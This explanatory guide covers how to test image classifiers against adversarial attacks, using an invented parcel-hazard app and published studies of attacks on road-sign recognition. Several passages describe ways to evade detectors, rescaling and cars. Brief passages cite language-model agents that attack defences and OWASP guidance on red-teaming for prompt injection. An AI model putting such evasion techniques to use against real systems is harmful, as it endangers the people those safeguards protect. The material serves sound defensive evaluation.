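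The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low cap on steps is hard to justify as part of the threat model.

Here is what the parcel team might see after the developers add their rounding step. All the figures are invented.

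| Run on photos of flammable diamonds | Labelled "no hazard" |
|---|---|
| White-box, 100 steps | 2% |
| White-box, 200 steps | 2% |
| White-box, no limit on the change | 31% |
| Black-box | 11% |
| White-box, on the version without rounding | 44% |

The first run alone would have met the 5% limit. Doubling the steps doesn't reveal the problem, because an attack with a gradient of zero doesn't move, however many steps it takes. Its few successes come from the random change it starts with. But the black-box attack does better than the white-box one, and the unlimited attack fails on most photos, so the 2% is not evidence of robustness. The last row confirms that the attack program itself works. When the team leaves the rounding out of the gradient calculation, following Athalye and colleagues, the rate rises to 43%.

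Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all. The checks can expose a weak attack, so the team should treat a run as invalid if it fails any of them. Passing every check does not prove that the attack was strong.

### Planting a failure the attack should find

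All these checks detect symptoms of a weak attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The tester hides an adversarial example in the model and sees whether the attack can find it. They call it the binarization test because it gives the classifier a new task with only two answers.

To run this test on one parcel photo, the team keeps the whole network except its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of the photo into scores. It makes 999 slightly altered copies inside the budget and one copy at the edge of the budget. It then trains a new last layer to output "0" for the original and the 999 copies, and "1" for the copy at the edge. If the new layer classifies all 1,001 images correctly, the team knows that at least one allowed change turns a "0" into a "1". It then runs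 its usual attack on this modified classifier, starting from the original photo.

The test score is the share of photos on which the attack finds such a change. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95 and also try several hundred random changes on each photo. If the random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted example was too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original evaluations failed it for eleven of them, including the two defences that had no known break at the time. For one of these two, the original attack scored 0.04, so it found the planted example on only about 20 of the 512 images. The code showed that part of the network kept readjusting during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's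 robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%.

The other defence used a detector, which the original attack did not take into account. To catch this, the test has a second, inverted version, where the attack has to find a change that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

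Two flawed evaluations passed. One used a sound attack but gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the mistake. The planted task can't reveal that error, because the modified classifier classifies every image correctly before the attack. The other evaluation passed because the test was too easy, with random changes succeeding more than 75% of the time.

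An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 and still broke their target defences. If an attack scores low on the test, the team should distrust its success rate only when that rate is also low.

### What a standard suite can settle

Writing an attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to remove much of the hand-tuning, and the RobustBench ranking uses it as its standard test. It combines four attacks:

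- two versions of a many-step gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, one raising the ordinary training error and the other using differences between raw scores, which multiplying all the scores by 100 would not affect;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that works;
- Square, which uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues examined a defence that shows why the variety matters. Its robust accuracy was 32.32% under the original attack, 8.16% under AutoAttack's self-adjusting gradient attack, and 0.71% under FAB.

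A standard attack suite can refute a claim of robustness, and it lets people compare ordinary classifiers without arguing over settings. But it isn't designed for the specific defence under test. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested.

One of those defences rejects an image if its scores shift too much when random noise is added. It detects standard attacks that make the classifier unusually confident, as well as those that barely cross the threshold. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered images so that their raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence's paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but the simplest version of the detector caught 17% of these images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

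The parcel team needs to adapt the suite for a more mundane reason. AutoAttack stops attacking a photo once any wrong label appears. If the first attack turns "flammable" into "corrosive", the later attacks never run on that photo, so they can't produce "no hazard". The team has to change both the attacks' goal and the stopping rule.

Since 2025, researchers have tried using AI agents to adapt attacks to specific defences. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues had language models attack published image defences using the original research code. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of the real ones. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the 13% is a poor guide to what an agent could do today. The gap between the two figures is still a reason to test such an agent on real code before trusting its failure to find an attack.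 Several safeguards on language models also had low reported attack success rates but failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Proofs as a lower bound

Better attacks can only lower the upper bound on true robust accuracy. To establish a lower bound, the team needs proofs. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the output. It is a lower bound because an input without a proof may still be safe.

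Exact proofs quickly become too expensive for large networks. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, gets round this by building a new classifier out of the old one. It adds random noise to a photo many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Shifting the photo slightly changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority can't lose it. If the winning label has probability p of at least one half, no change with an L2 distance below

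$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, r is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. With p at 0.5, it is zero.

This guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, because the team has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies and use a lower confidence bound. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs per photo and may be less accurate than the original. It also limits the attacker's changes by L2 distance. A distance of 0.32 allows the attacker to change only about 104 of the 150,528 values in a large photo by 8/255 each, while the company's budget allows changes of that size to all of them.

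Zimmermann and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that certified defences had not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training as measured by attacks. Part of that gap may come from comparing a lower bound on robustness, which proofs give for certified defences, with an upper bound, which attacks give for adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues add that a proof covers only the specific inputs it was run on, so robustness on new uploads still has to be estimated from a sample, even when every proof is correct.

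If the proofs and the attacks concern the same classifier, photos and budget, the proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy and the attacks give an upper bound. Suppose the team can prove that 300 of its 1,000 photos are safe, and 475 are still classified correctly after both attacks (these figures are also invented). True robust accuracy on these photos is then between 30% and 47.5%. The remaining 175 photos have neither a proof nor a successful attack, so whether they are safe is unknown. The team can also check for photos that have both a proof and a successful attack. If there are any, either the proof is faulty or the attack exceeded the budget.

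The bracket matters most when the company's limit falls inside it. If the attacks turn 2% of the photos of flammable diamonds into "no hazard", and a proof rules that label out for 90%, the true rate on those photos is between 2% and 10%. The company's limit is 5%, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier passes. Collecting more photos won't settle this, so the team has to find a stronger attack, which could raise the lower figure above 5%, or prove that more of the photos can't be turned into "no hazard", which could bring the upper figure below 5%.

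## What a test result says about the system in use

An attack success rate measures how often a classifier errs on a set of altered photos. The parcel company cares whether boxes of petrol travel as ordinary freight, and ultimately whether fires result. This involves three separate claims: the model errs on altered test photos, the whole system errs, and harm follows. Evidence for one claim supports the next only if somebody has examined the steps in between.

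The step from system errors to harm is mostly guesswork. Suppose a test finds that 6.9% of altered photos get a box past every check. With the company's earlier guesses of 500 attempts a year and one fire per 10,000 such boxes (all invented), about 35 boxes a year would get through, with a 0.3% yearly chance of a fire. The team can measure the 6.9% by testing, but attacking a classifier won't make the other two estimates more accurate.

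### One photo on its way through the app

Suppose the company has added a safeguard. If the classifier's highest score is below 0.8, a clerk looks at the photo and decides where the box goes. The developers have also dropped their rounding step and retrained the classifier on attacked photos. An uploaded photo now goes through resizing, JPEG compression (which discards fine detail), the classifier, the 0.8 cut-off and sometimes the clerk.

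The team attacks 1,000 photos of flammable diamonds at 8/255, once with an attack designed for the model alone and once with an attack that accounts for the resizing and compression. These counts are invented too.

| Where the team reads the result | Attack designed for the bare model | Attack designed for the app |
|---|---|---|
| "No hazard" from the bare model | 120 | – |
| "No hazard" after resizing and compression | 31 | 90 |
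| "No hazard" with a score of at least 0.8 | 9 | 62 |
| Box goes to ordinary freight | 13 | 69 |

Most attacks that succeed on the bare model lose their effect before the image reaches the classifier. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) explains how this can happen. Cropping and rescaling move the attacker's pattern out of position, and JPEG compression removes small changes. But an attacker who knows about these steps can plan for them, so the 31 is a poor guide to what such an attacker can do.

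The same initial drop occurs with recent models. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that predict where to click in a screenshot. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the untargeted success rate from about 75% to below 21% on one model, and from about 73% to below 17% on another. It also lowered the first model's clean accuracy by five points. The attack did not account for the compression, and *MissClick* does not claim robustness against one that does.

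Those are vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. A company could use one as a classifier by asking it which hazard label a photo shows. Choosing a point on a screen is a different task, so the click results don't measure how often the model would mislabel a parcel. The company would have to run its own test, and the version under test would include the wording of the question and the randomness setting.

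The last row of the table includes seven boxes that the clerk let through. The classifier had labelled three of the photos "no hazard" with a low score. It labelled the other four "flammable", but with too little confidence to skip review by the clerk, who misread the small preview. A test that checked only the label would count those four as failed attacks.

Resizing can also turn a failed attack into a successful one. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes image-scaling attacks, in which the altered picture looks like the original at full size but shrinks to a different picture that the attacker chose. Suppose an app shrinks photos fourfold in each direction by keeping one pixel from every block of 16. An attacker who repaints only those pixels, 6.25% of the photo, controls the whole image the classifier receives. The parcel app averages each block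 instead, so repainting one pixel changes the block's average by at most 16 levels. A bare-model test would miss this difference because it starts after the shrinking.

### Road signs, from the lab to the car

Unlike a parcel sender, someone who wants to fool a car can't set the pixels directly and has to change the sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They computed the pattern from photos taken at many distances and angles, kept it within the sign's surface, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

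In the lab, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted a success only if the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. The stickers fooled the classifier from all 15 positions. The researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The classifier read 84.8% of those frames as a speed limit sign.

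This was still a test of a classifier, because the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a partly random crop, the share of pictures labeled "speed limit 45" fell to 70%, although 90% got some wrong label. A car also needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), other researchers found that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did work on detectors.

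In their lab test, the confidence score for "speed limit 45" was above 0.5 from 11 of the 15 positions but never reached 0.8. A car that ignored every reading below 0.8 would have ignored all 15 false speed limits, and it would also have missed the stop sign each time. That cut-off would therefore stop an attacker who wants the car to adopt the wrong speed limit, but not one who wants it to drive through the junction.

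#### Cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested physical attacks on four car models from leading US brands. They rebuilt three published methods, including Eykholt's, and used two public models to design stickers meant to hide a sign. They drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models other than those used to design them.

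Neither percentage measures the risk to a particular car. Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car, so 6.67% understates the risk to that car. Three failed attacks in three runs are weak evidence that a car is safe, because the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 63%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that memory explains much of the drop. When they showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, three of the four cars still behaved as if it were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. To make the car see a sign that doesn't exist, one moment is enough. If the approach has m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent chance p, then

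$$\Pr(\text{hide a real sign})=p^m,\qquad \Pr(\text{fake a sign})=1-(1-p)^m.$$

With p at 50% and five moments, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and fakes one 97% of the time. A report that gave only the per-frame rate would show 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to Eykholt's method, on a model whose internals the attacker knew. The average success rate was 57% per frame but 6.6% for the whole approach to the sign. The true rate for the whole approach may be higher than 6.6%, because attacks on neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together.

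*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to make pictures that resemble adverts or graffiti but that a car reads as a traffic sign. The pictures fooled the sign recognition in two commercial cars 97% of the time. In a study with 121 people, only 21% saw a real sign in them.

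The experiment also simulated a whole drive. The car stopped for the new pictures in all ten runs and never stopped for pictures made with earlier methods. The earlier pictures could also fool the car's sign recognition, but only from close up, when it was too late for the car to react. The experiment therefore separates model errors from system errors quite clearly. It counted stops, not collisions, so any harm has to be inferred.

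Lemeire and colleagues note that researchers call some attacks on radar recognition "physical" although nobody has demonstrated one outside a simulation. It is therefore worth checking what a paper means by the word.

### Queries, time and alarms

What the app displays affects how much a smuggler without the model file learns from each upload. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) report in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* that with 10,000 queries, the best attack using only labels succeeded 20% of the time. Attacks using every score succeeded almost always. When the system revealed only the top score, an attack they adapted for that case succeeded just over 30% of the time. The parcel company would therefore reveal a lot to the smuggler by displaying all the scores.

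A cap on uploads is less effective against an attacker who has their own similar models. In a test where attackers saw all the scores, a standard attack needed 2,317 queries on average. Suya and colleagues first tried to fool four local models, then used the standard attack only on the images that did not fool the target. Their method needed 117 queries on average, and both methods succeeded every time. A cap of 500 uploads per account would have stopped a typical run of the first attack but had little effect on the second.

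Local computing time also affects whether an attack succeeds. Researchers often give every attack the same number of steps, such as 40, but a smuggler with more time can keep going. With more steps, the success rate of one attack in the study rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. That attack did slightly worse than another when both took 100 steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Against one model with adversarial training, however, success peaked after about ten steps. For a black-box test, the parcel team should probably state the hours of computing time and the computer used as well as the number of uploads, and try several stopping points on practice photos.

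Queries also differ in how likely they are to expose the attacker. An upload classified as "no hazard" looks like thousands of others, but one classified as "flammable" may lead a clerk to investigate. Suppose half of an attack's queries return "flammable" and a clerk investigates one in 100 of those (invented figures). Each query then has a 0.5% chance of being investigated, and the chance that nobody notices n queries is 0.995ⁿ if the checks are independent. That is 56% for 117 queries and 0.7% for 1,000. The log should therefore include a separate count of "flammable" results, since an attacker may accept more queries overall to get fewer of them.

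An alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time. If the clerk reads it the next morning, the box may already be on a plane. In its procedure for prompt injection, the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to consider the response and the response time when an attack succeeds but triggers an alert.

### When to test the bare model

A test of the bare model still has two uses. It shows what could happen if the model file leaked and the safeguards around it failed. Those safeguards can weaken without any change to the model, for example if a manager lowers a cut-off or cuts the number of clerks. The test also gives an early warning, because the developers can attack 1,000 photos before the app exists, while Wang and colleagues could run only three drives per combination.

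The attack success rate can be higher for the whole system than for the bare model. The other stages can block attacks, but the image-scaling attack and the misled clerk both add successes. The company needs a system test if it wants to make any claim about the boxes, or if it relies on the clerk to bring the rate below its limit.

For prompt injection, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same versions and settings as in production and sending attacks to the system's interface instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters. For AI agents, it suggests checking that safeguards work under normal conditions before attacking them, and then testing whether fatigue or false urgency lets attacks get past human reviewers. Both checks apply to the parcel clerk, who may do well with ten photos but badly by the three-hundredth.

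The team can limit the clerks' work in the system test by using its log to find the altered photos that scored below 0.8. Only those need to go to a clerk, mixed with ordinary uploads so that the clerk doesn't know which photos are altered.

### What to report and when to test again

Any test report has to state the success condition, the input sample, the attacker's knowledge and limits, and the aggregation rule, or nobody can check whether a comparison is valid in the sense of Chouldechova and colleagues. For a system in use, the report also needs:

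- the point where the altered input entered and the point where the team read the result, such as "uploaded through the app, read at the label";
- the version of every stage in between, including the resizing method, the compression quality and the cut-off;
- the counts behind each percentage, with the confidence bound and the result on unaltered inputs;
- the attacks, their running time, and the outcome of the checks on whether they worked properly;
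- the kinds of attack that nobody tried.

A result applies to the configuration that the team tested. A new model version needs a new run, even if the change is small. Replaying the old altered photos is a quick first check, but a pass is weak evidence that the new model resists evasion, because the team designed those photos for the old model.

Changes outside the model can also require a new test. If the app switches to a resizing method that skips pixels, the image-scaling attack becomes possible with no change to the classifier. If the company raises the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9, the team can't rely on recounting the logged scores, because its attack may have stopped once the score reached 0.8. The team also has to test again if the app starts to display scores or somebody steals the model file, because the attacker then knows more.

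A stronger attack can make a test result obsolete even if the system hasn't changed. The OWASP AI Exchange advises repeating prompt-injection tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and reviewing the choice of attacks as the state of the art changes. The parcel team could follow that advice and also try each promising new attack on its practice photos between scheduled runs. If the new attack does clearly better there, a full run on fresh photos is justified.

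### The parcel verdict

The team can now write its verdict from the invented run above. The classifier had already labeled 10 of the 1,000 photos "no hazard" before the attack.

> This version of the classifier fails the company's 5% limit. In the test, an attacker who knew the model and the app's processing changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The classifier then labelled 90 of 1,000 photos of flammable-hazard diamonds "no hazard" (9.0%, and at least 7.5% with 95% confidence), compared with 10 without an attack. With the cut-off and the clerk in place, 69 of the 1,000 boxes would have gone to ordinary freight. A stronger attack could raise both figures. The team did not measure the rate for a sender who has only the app, or estimate how many senders will try this or how often a fire would result.
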